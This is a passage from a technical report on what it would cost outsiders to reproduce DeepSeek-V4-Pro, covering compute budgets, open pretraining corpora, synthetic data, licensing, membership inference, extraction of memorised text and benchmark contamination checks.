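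An outsider repeating Olmo 3 can avoid nearly all of these development costs because the Allen Institute released the data mixtures, synthetic examples and settings from its experiments. Repeating the training would cost close to the $3 million for the final runs, or less for one model. DeepSeek's release does not include comparable data. If development took the same proportion of computing for V4-Pro as for Olmo 3, the 16-bit estimate would rise to about $65 million to $305 million. This figure is very rough, because developers run most of their experiments on small models, so development costs need not rise in proportion to the cost of the final run. DeepSeek could also build on the corpus and software it already had for V3.

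### What company accounts show

Denain and Wu reached a similar conclusion from financial records. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on computing for research and development when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu listed the models each company released, allowing for a three-month delay between spending and release, and estimated the cost of their final runs with the formula above. They compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

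Final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and undisclosed training. The MiniMax result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost they could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers the share to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 6.4 to 23.5. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes research on video. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers computing it bought from other companies but not its own hardware, so its true share may be lower. The article gives two different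 ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix.

Another difficulty is that the study measures dollars. Experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. Final runs would therefore account for a larger share of operations than of dollars. Morrison and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same point, which seems mistaken.

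The OpenAI figure is also two years old. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, including what it needs to serve its users. Nobody outside the company knows whether the split between experiments and final runs has changed. Still, the final run comes out as the smaller part whether the estimate is based on measured GPU-hours or company accounts.

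### How much a follower can skip

These totals may overstate what an imitator needs to spend. The first company to build a new kind of model also pays for the ideas that fail. A later company can read the first one's papers, hear rumours about what worked, study the finished model's behaviour or use its outputs for distillation. Even knowing that something is possible can save a company from trying approaches that don't work.

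Denain and Wu point out that, if this is right, followers should devote more of their computing to final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which fits both the prediction and Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Z.ai does not fit the prediction, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and the evidence from MiniMax is weaker still if its high share comes mainly from one video model.

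Individual projects give better evidence that copying helps. Engineering Group took design ideas from two existing open-weight models, based its tokenizer on a third, and adapted training code from another project. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer and quickly applied it to the larger one.

Copied settings do not always work, however. The K2-Horizon team started with a batch size close to DeepSeek-V3's because it planned to train on a similar number of tokens, but it still needed to run small-scale tests. Halving the batch in those tests reduced the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 per cent, although the gains on separate test data were smaller and in one case disappeared. The team halved the batch for its largest model.

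An outsider's costs therefore depend largely on what the original developer has released. If the complete recipe and data are available, as for Olmo 3, the cost of the final run is a reasonable estimate. If there is only a technical report, the outsider doesn't have to search for an architecture but still has to choose the data mixtures, which was among the most expensive parts of Olmo 3's development. For V4-Pro, the total is probably between the cost of one run and the several-fold larger amount that Olmo 3's ratio implies.

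### What smaller organisations can afford

An ordinary university laboratory can now afford to train a small model from scratch. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained a model with 2 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens for about $6,900. They used RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards, at the equivalent of about 31 cents an hour each. The run took 17.6 days, first on 24 cards and then on 96. On the team's tests, the model came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The reasons for the low cost included cheaper hardware, 8-bit arithmetic, a more efficient optimiser and ordering the data so that better examples came later.

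The $6,900 covers only the two phases of the final run, not the experiments used to select the data. An investment firm also provided some of the computing. The saving is still large. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating SmolLM3-3B, another small model with a published recipe, would cost $719,000 by the same accounting.

A laboratory can also buy its own machine. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) calculated that a server with four H100s, which cost $130,000 at the time, could train a model with 1 billion weights in eight or nine days. With the purchase price spread over five years of use, the hardware would cost about $600 per run.

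The projects in the table differ in size. The last two rows cover only pretraining, estimated with the formula and the 16-bit assumptions, while the EngGPT2 and Olmo 3 figures also include later stages.

| Project | Organisation | Weights | Tokens in pretraining | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | University laboratory | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | $6,900 |
| EngGPT2 | IT company | 16 billion, 3 billion active | 2.5 trillion | €500,000 |
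| Olmo 3 32B | Non-profit institute | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | $2.75 million |
| K2-Horizon, six models | University institute | 0.9 to 375 billion | 5 to 22 trillion each | $10–47 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI company | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | 33 trillion | $12–55 million |

A company with half a million euros can train a model like EngGPT2 if its first serious attempt succeeds. Public consortia have worked at a larger scale for some years. BLOOM's developers estimated the cost of their computing, including preliminary experiments, at the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million. Such projects may also get time on public supercomputers, as the Allen Institute did for its synthetic data, and then pay much less than the rental price.

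A well-funded university pretrained the six K2-Horizon models with about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula, or 87 per cent of the figure for V4-Pro. Half of that went on the model with 32 billion weights, all of them active. The largest model has 375 billion weights but needed half as much computation as the 32-billion-weight model, because it uses 23 billion weights at a time and trained on fewer tokens. A few universities could therefore afford the computing for a single pretraining run of V4-Pro's size, if they could find 33 trillion suitable tokens.

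## Assembling training data of comparable quality

An outsider who wants to repeat DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining needs about 33 trillion tokens of text like DeepSeek's, and the company does not list its sources. A list would be of limited help, because most developers start from Common Crawl's snapshots of the web and the resulting dataset depends on how they process them. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, extracted 240 trillion tokens from the snapshots made before 2023 and kept 3.8 trillion as a training dataset called DCLM-Baseline. FineWeb-Edu, which the company Hugging Face made from the same archive, has 1.3 trillion. Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, trained otherwise identical models on the two datasets and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline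 scored 53 per cent, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 43.

### From web pages to training text

The first step is to extract the text from each page's HTML and drop menus, adverts and other clutter. Three free programs, resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, do this by different rules. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran all three on the same crawl and applied DCLM-Baseline's filters to the results. Only 39 per cent of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one program. Combining the three versions, with looser filters for two of them, gave up to 71 per cent more tokens, and models trained on the combined text scored about the same on general tests.

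The choice of program mattered much more for tables. With extra table-rich pages in the training mix, a model with 7 billion weights scored 11.9 on questions about Wikipedia tables when resiliparse extracted the text, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText, which generally deletes tables. Even with DeepSeek's exact list of websites, an outsider using a different program would get different text.

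The next steps delete most of what is left. The Olmo team published the counts for its web data, which came from 104 snapshots:

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Extracted pages | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
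| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Ettinger and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove pages from blocklisted sites, pages that were very short or very long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases. They then used a small classifier to identify each page's language and kept only the English pages. Rules like these also discard good text. Su and colleagues found that a standard set of rules removed 18 per cent of the tokens that a quality classifier rated highly, so they applied the rules only to pages with low ratings.

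To find near-copies, the Olmo team used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short fingerprint that is similar for documents with mostly the same wording. The team then compared the likely matches more closely and kept the most recent copy. The DCLM-Baseline team was less thorough, searching for near-copies only within separate portions of the data, and about three quarters of the dataset's 3.8 trillion tokens repeat text found elsewhere in it.

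A quality classifier then scores the remaining pages. Developers train it on examples of text they want and text they don't. For DCLM-Baseline, the wanted examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and the classifier learned to predict the ratings. In the DataComp-LM experiments, a 7-billion-weight model's MMLU score ranged from 35 to 44 per cent depending on details of the classifier, and human judgements of quality were a poor guide to choosing training text. Su and colleagues found that the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers each caught only about a tenth of the good text. They combined three classifiers by taking each page's highest score.

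The developer also has to decide how much of each kind of text to use. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. It trained many models with 30 million weights, each on a different mix, and fitted a formula to predict test results from the proportions. This search, which added to the development costs described above, favoured science, mathematics and software. Within each topic, the team repeated the best pages up to seven times and dropped the worst.

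Many developers now finish by having a language model rewrite part of the text. Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo, an open-weight model with 12 billion weights, to rewrite poor pages in the style of Wikipedia and to turn good ones into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. This produced 1.9 trillion tokens. Repeating the same text brings little benefit after about four passes, so they reworded the best pages to get more use out of them.

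### Experiments that change only the data

Before DataComp-LM, researchers often compared datasets using models that also differed in architecture, settings or length of training. Li, Fang and colleagues held these constant and varied only the data, running 416 experiments on models with 412 million to 7 billion parameters. Their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, produced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64 per cent on MMLU. This was 6.6 points higher than the best earlier model with open data, and training took 40 per cent less compute.

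Datasets that did well with small models usually did well with large ones too, so outsiders can test their choices of data with little compute. Researchers still use the test bed for this. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) describes experiments on choosing pages by their place in the web's network of links, using the test bed's two smallest model sizes.

In its experiment, Nvidia trained 8-billion-weight models on 1 trillion tokens. In every run, the same code, papers, books and other specialised text made up 27 per cent of the data, and only the web text changed.

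| Web text | Size in tokens | Distinct tokens from real pages | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The first and last rows differ by 7 points on average and by 16 on MMLU. Training settings have a smaller but noticeable effect. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard 8-billion-weight model trained with the same data and budget as Nvidia's scored 2.5 points higher after a more careful choice of learning rate.

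The dataset in the last row may owe some of its lead to its format. Nearly half of it consists of synthetic questions and answers, some of them multiple-choice, like MMLU. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a direct test for this effect, in which the developers trained two models from the same checkpoint and added 7 per cent instruction data to the training of only one. They also released separate models of both kinds so that others could account for the effect when reading the scores.

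Which dataset is better can also depend on the skill being tested. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), small models that differed only in their training text ranked differently on a test of grammar than on a test of tracking a changing situation.

The proportions in which data sources are mixed also matter. *LinMix* compares methods of choosing these proportions, using the same 416-billion-token corpus. Its own method improved a 4-billion-weight model's score by 46 per cent on a programming test and 14 per cent on school mathematics, relative to older methods. The best mix may change with the size of the model. When the K2-Horizon team trained models with 1.5 billion weights, a mix rich in instruction-style examples averaged 40.5 on 13 tests, compared with 36.6 for a web-heavy mix. For a model with 31 billion weights, the team forecast that the web-heavy mix would score higher,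 by 57.4 to 55.1, and followed that forecast. The team extrapolated this reversal from models at most a twentieth of the size, so it is weaker evidence than a measured result.

With enough computing power, filtering might stop helping. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, but for models with 330 million weights or more, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss after many passes over the data. The strictest filter left only 2 per cent of the text, so models trained on that version had much less to learn from.

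The samples were small, and the main measure was loss rather than test scores. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the full 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could outperform filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 100,000 times the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro, so outsiders will need filters for a long time.

### Open corpora and their few publishers

Outsiders can use Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 corpus, instead of running the whole pipeline themselves. It comes with its processing code. Web pages make up 76 per cent of the training mix, academic PDFs 14 per cent and program code 7 per cent. Most of the rest is mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The PDFs came from the Allen Institute's own crawl of 238 million documents, of which it kept 108 million after removing duplicates, poor text and documents with sensitive personal information. The corpus is almost entirely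 English, so someone building a multilingual model needs other sources.

Nvidia's Nemotron collection is broader. Since the first Nemotron-CC, the company has added newer web datasets and separate ones for code, mathematics, law and instructions. Motif Technologies, a South Korean company, used them to train Motif 3, a model with 314 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70 per cent of the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens came from the Nemotron releases, some after further filtering. The company collected most of the rest itself. An outsider could therefore download most of the raw text, but could not obtain the other 30 per cent or reproduce the exact selection. The token count also depends on the tokenizer, and the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with the others the company tested.

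Other developers use data from the same publishers. The K2-Horizon team prepared about 7.5 trillion tokens from Nvidia's releases, though it did not necessarily train on all of them. The Olmo team reused text that the DataComp-LM researchers had extracted, code that Hugging Face had selected, and questions and answers from Nvidia. A mistake in one popular dataset, or a set of poisoned documents, could affect several model families at once. Similar scores from these models are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the models share so much data.

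### Synthetic text and the models that wrote it

The K2-Horizon models, released in November 2026, depend even more on text written by other models. Four of the six trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and the largest on about 15 trillion. *K2-Horizon* puts the synthetic part at about 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, both open-weight models, wrote most of it.

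For mathematics, the team collected about 250 million problems and had both models write out their reasoning and solutions. GPT-OSS then rewrote many of the solutions as study guides and dialogues. The largest set, of 3.2 trillion tokens, started from questions people had asked online. For each question, a search program found eight related web documents, and GPT-OSS used them to write a new document, such as a legal memo, a lesson plan or a project timeline.

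At this scale, a model easily repeats itself. The team varied the instructions by randomly combining settings such as topic, difficulty and style, and measured repetition by compressing the results, since repetitive text compresses more. The final version compressed about as much as ordinary web text. The team also deleted an obvious habit, the "Good luck!" that ended 73 per cent of GPT-OSS's programming tasks, but subtler habits may well remain.

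The team did not check most of the synthetic answers. It argues that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that discarding it would make the data less varied. This argument is more convincing for mathematical methods than for facts, because the only token that matters in a factual answer may be the wrong one.

Neither Alibaba nor OpenAI has published the pretraining data of these models, and GPT-OSS is among those without the summary that the EU requires. Mistral also has not released the training data of Mistral NeMo, which generated the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. An outsider can download K2-Horizon's synthetic text and generate more with the published code, but cannot trace the source of a statement that came from the generating model's training data.

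This also makes contamination harder to rule out. The K2-Horizon team removed more than 88,000 documents that shared wording with test questions, but its method cannot find questions that a model has paraphrased or translated.

### Copyright and licences

Publishing a corpus means republishing other people's text, which the copyright exceptions for training do not generally allow. Nvidia released Nemotron-CC under Common Crawl's terms of use, but Common Crawl does not own the pages and cannot grant permission to republish them. The K2-Horizon team published its own web collection under an open licence, but not its multilingual text or the public datasets it had added, which others must get from the original publishers. Synthetic text can also come with conditions. The K2-Horizon team removed the outputs of Llama and of a Qwen2.5 model from Nvidia's instruction data, presumably because of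 those models' licences.

The developers of Apertus, a group led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, document their training data mainly through a public list. It gives the version and licence of every dataset behind Apertus 1.5, and anyone can download the datasets from their publishers. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains how the developers chose the datasets. They excluded material licensed only for research or non-commercial use, and "share-alike" material, whose licences require adaptations to carry the same terms. For some mixed collections, they approved individual sources instead of relying on the licence for the whole collection.

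They also follow robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what they may copy, and they remove a site's pages from older crawls if its owner has since opted out. This respects the owners' wishes but makes the dataset harder to reproduce exactly, because anyone who applies the rule a year later will get a smaller one. The rule can't be applied to datasets that don't record where an item first appeared, such as some image collections.

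During training, the program leaves a random subset of tokens out of the loss to prevent the model from memorising passages word for word. This makes the model less likely to reproduce protected text, but it doesn't settle whether a publisher may distribute the text itself.

Apertus 1.5 depends on other publishers as well. Almost half of the text in its first two training stages came from a Hugging Face selection of DCLM data, and 22 per cent of the text in the third stage came from Nvidia. If a publisher withdraws a dataset, outsiders will still be able to identify it from the list but no longer be able to use the list to obtain it. The project itself had to restart training its smaller model because, without a complete list, the first run had silently left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code, which were scattered across personal folders.

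### How far fully open models still trail

Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. By late 2026 that is true of some skills but not others. The K2-Horizon team tested its largest model after mid-training against finished open-weight models of roughly similar size:

| Test | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.5 | 92.5 | 89.7 | 92.8 |
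| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 82.6 | 84.4 | 82.3 | 88.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 84.9 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 81.6 |
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 92.5 | 90.0 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| MBPP, short programs | 93.8 | 96.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |

The comparison slightly favours the rivals, because K2-Horizon had not yet gone through post-training. The finished model scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, ahead of four newer open-weight models, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not one of them. It remained weaker on expert-level science.

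Olmo 3.1 Think shows a similar pattern against Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model of the same size. It scored higher on the 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9) but lower on advanced science questions (57.5 to 67.3). Qwen3-32B was trained on about six times as many tokens.

Data could explain much of this. Developers can generate mathematical problems in almost any number, but a model can only learn a fact from text that contains it. Companies that keep their data private may have larger crawls, more books or licensed material. In Nvidia's experiment, changing only the web text moved MMLU scores by 16 points, which is much more than the remaining gaps. In a longer run, Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 70.3 on MMLU to Llama's 65.3, although only about half of its training tokens came from Nemotron-CC.

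Architecture seems to matter less than training data, at least within K2-Horizon. Two of its models trained on the same data, one using 32 billion weights for each token and the other fewer than 5 billion. They scored 88.1 and 86.9 on MMLU and had almost identical scores in competition mathematics.

None of this separates the effect of the private data's quality from the effects of its quantity or of better post-training. To do that, someone would have to train the same model on an open corpus and on Alibaba's or DeepSeek's private corpus, and only those companies can run that experiment.

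## Finding out from the weights what a model was trained on

DeepSeek has not published V4-Pro's training data, but training leaves traces of the data in the weights. An auditor might want to know whether the company trained on a particular document, whether the corpus contained the questions from a published test, or how much training text the model can reproduce. The auditor can sometimes use the weights to prove that a passage was in the corpus, but cannot use them to prove that a text was absent. The weights are much less useful for a document that appeared in the corpus only once.

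### Testing a single document

Membership inference means using a model's outputs to judge whether a text was in its training data. It relies on the loss, which training lowers for the text it uses. An auditor runs the document through the model and averages the loss over its tokens. A low result is not enough, because some text is easy to predict. Any good model has a low loss on a standard copyright notice, for example. The auditor therefore needs a reference, ideally a second model trained in the same way on the same data without the document:

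score = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

The auditor calls the document a member of the training data if its score is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the auditor scores texts known to be absent from the data and finds the level that only a small share of them, such as 1 per cent, exceed. This share is the false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of real members that score above the threshold.

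Many studies also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test can have a fairly good AUC and still identify very few members at a low false-positive rate.

False positives matter because often few of the texts being tested were in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 texts, 100 of which were in the training data, and the test flags 5 per cent of those 100 and 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 5 texts that were in the data and 99 that were not, so about 95 per cent of the flagged texts would be false positives.

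Real tests perform about this badly. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the smallest Olmo 2 model, which has 1 billion weights. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They used the Allen Institute's own run, on otherwise identical data in the same order, as the reference.

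For documents that were new to the model and inserted once, training lowered the loss by an average of 0.022 per token, which is equivalent to raising each token's probability by about 2 per cent. The inserted document showed the larger improvement in 85 per cent of pairs, so the effect was real, but it varied too much between documents to identify most of the inserted ones. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the test caught 3.8 per cent of them. Adjusting each score for the random variation between tokens raised this to 8.8 per cent.

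No outside auditor would have such a good reference. Banaei and colleagues also tried more realistic ones:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None, using the loss alone | 0.519 | Not reported |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

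The last column is instead about whether the developer trained on a whole collection of documents. Small differences add up across a collection, so with the best reference, 13 pairs were enough to detect training 80 per cent of the time at the usual 5 per cent significance level. This is more promising for a publisher with many articles, but each article needs a matching one that the developer did not use.

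Nobody outside DeepSeek has the data to retrain a reference model for V4-Pro. Outsiders have a better chance of identifying data used after pretraining. *Beyond Data Privacy*, a 2025 survey of privacy risks, describes membership inference as markedly more effective on fine-tuned models. The base model, which DeepSeek offers as a separate download, could serve as a reference for that stage, but only a rough one, because the finished model differs from it in so many ways.

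### Why one pass over a large corpus leaves so little

A document that appears once in a corpus of trillions of tokens contributes to a single small adjustment of the weights, which later training partly overwrites. Repetition makes detection much easier. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers into the training data, the test detected 6 per cent of those inserted once, 14 per cent of those inserted twice, 41 per cent of those inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times. These rates are imprecise because each is based on only about 100 pairs. Even at 79 per cent, the auditor in the earlier example would flag 79 members and 99 non-members.

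The largest study of a method that needs more computation had similar results. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on random parts of a public web dataset. For each text, they compared the tested model's loss with the losses of 128 reference models, some trained on that text and some not. For models trained with one pass over an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. Training a 44-million-weight model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

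Large developers repeat some of their training data, as the Olmo team did with its best web pages, so some ordinary pages may be easier to detect than these one-pass results suggest.

The type of text also matters. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on Olmo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, using text from nine sources. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion weights but hardly any further. The best methods had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, adjusts the loss for how well a standard compression program can shrink the text. The main exception was text from purpose-built mathematics datasets. On Olmo 3, the five best methods separated the school mathematics problems in the training data from similar unused ones with an AUC of 0.95 or more.

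### Misleading comparisons of old and new documents

Auditors rarely know which texts a developer left out. Many studies have therefore treated documents from before the model's training cutoff as members of the training set and later ones as non-members. Some reported AUCs of about 0.8, but old and new documents also differ in ways unrelated to training, such as the events they mention. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple classifiers could separate the two groups better than the published methods did, without using the language model.

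Shi and colleagues measured the distortion by testing the same methods on matched and unmatched texts. For mathematical web pages, using unmatched texts raised the plain loss test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the compression-based test's AUC by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't correct for the distortion by subtracting a fixed amount.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) takes this argument further. To know a test's false-positive rate, an auditor needs a fair sample of texts that could have been in the training data but weren't. A newspaper that has published its whole archive online usually has no such sample, and its newer articles can't serve as one because they cover different events. A publisher can create a sample before publishing, for instance by writing two versions of a text and tossing a coin to decide which to put online.

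Training on similar documents can also cause false alarms. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the loss on scientific papers they never inserted into the training data fell by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on other papers of the same kind. The loss on papers they did insert fell by only 0.023 more. An unusually low loss on a publisher's articles may therefore mean that the model trained on its competitors' articles instead.

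### Extracting memorised text

Reproducing a long, distinctive passage is much stronger evidence. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and check whether it continues with the other 50. An auditor who has the weights can run the whole passage through the model once, without generating any text, to get the probability of each correct token, then multiply these to get the probability of the whole continuation. The product is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 90 per cent, the probability of all 50 would be about 0.5 per cent.

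Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this test to 200 books and 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if its continuation had a probability of at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in a thousand attempts. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. The table shows how much of two of them lay within passages above a stricter and a looser threshold:

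| Model trained on Books3 | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 50% | At least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.3% | 90.9% | 0.12% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 4.4% | 25.5% | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.08% | 0.40% | 0.26% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that it could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from the first few words. It had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. However, most models had not memorised most of the books, and a random passage from Books3 could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

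The Pythia row shows that a failed extraction doesn't prove a book was absent from the training data. Pythia was trained on both books, yet the test recovered almost none of either. An auditor who didn't know what was in the data might wrongly conclude that the developer had left the books out.

A successful extraction is convincing only if the model could not have guessed the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues checked this with four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training cutoff. No passages reached the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. In their tests, Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. An extraction therefore shows that the passage was somewhere in the training data, but the source may have been a quotation or another copy.

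These checks let the team draw conclusions about developers that don't disclose their training data. DeepSeek's first model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 all gave high probabilities to text unique to particular books, so the team concluded that the developers had trained them on at least parts of those books. An auditor could apply the same method to V4-Pro's base model.

### How long a match has to be

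Short passages produce more matches but weaker evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2 model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 later ones. The model correctly continued 7.5 per cent of the older passages for 10 tokens, but also about 1.8 per cent of the later ones, so a capable model would have guessed around a quarter of the apparently memorised continuations without training on them. With 50 tokens, it continued 0.74 per cent of the older passages and only one of the later ones, which turned out to have been in the training data.

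Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the usual minimum length for a match. Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book. That paper counted matches of only five words, pooled them over 100 attempts for each excerpt, and used prompts containing detailed summaries of the text. The disputed percentages are poor evidence of what DeepSeek trained on, but Cooper accepts that some of the paper's other results, with matches hundreds of words long, are genuine extractions.

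A comparison with similar unseen text can also reveal memorisation that an auditor limited to a chat window would miss. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. After the team removed quotations from older works, continuations from the later books had probabilities of at most 10⁻²¹. For each pair, any continuation from the earlier book with a probability above the later book's level was evidence of memorisation. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

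Membership inference and extraction can also give different results for the same text. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' method most strongly classed as members, 713 were in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. This difference matters for a copyright claim about a model's outputs, because proof that a developer used a text does not show that users can obtain it from the model.

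### Looking for test questions

None of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman audited fully reported the overlap between training data and published tests, so outsiders have to look for contamination themselves, usually without access to the training data.

One method for detecting whether a model was trained on a benchmark uses the order of the benchmark's questions. A benchmark is often a public file whose questions could be in any order. An auditor calculates the probability the model gives to the file in its published order, then repeats this with the questions shuffled. If the published order is more probable than 99 random ones, the chance of this happening without contamination is 1 in 100. As *Excess Separability* (2026) explains, the method is statistically sound but detects only the file as a whole. It misses questions that entered the training data one at a time, in a different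 format or reworded.

The usual search for test questions in training data also misses reworded ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, a 2026 study of reworded test questions, compared how major developers, including DeepSeek, remove test questions from their data. Most search for n-grams (runs of a fixed number of words or tokens) or other exact matches. When the study searched Olmo 3's corpus for programming problems with the same meaning as test questions, it found translations, solutions in other programming languages and more general problems whose answers covered the test question.

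Training a model on reworded test questions can raise its scores on the original questions. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports this effect in models that handle both images and text.

Another approach is to reword the questions and see whether the score drops. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with 100 questions from MMLU and six models. Accuracy fell by an average of 7 percentage points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly, and by nearly 20 points in law and ethics. However, indirect wording may be harder to understand. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail an original question and then answer a reworded version correctly, which memorisation of the original can't explain. A drop is better evidence of memorisation if it is clearly larger than the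 drop when new questions of similar difficulty are reworded in the same way.

Different methods can also give very different estimates of contamination. The MMLU study searched for the wording of 513 questions and classed 13.8 per cent as contaminated. When it hid parts of the same questions and asked the models to fill them in, it flagged an average of 72.5 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6 per cent of the questions but reproduced none exactly. The study interprets this as a sign of memorisation spread across many sources. But a strong model could also have guessed the missing parts, so the fill-in results are not a reliable estimate of contamination.

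### Searching an open corpus

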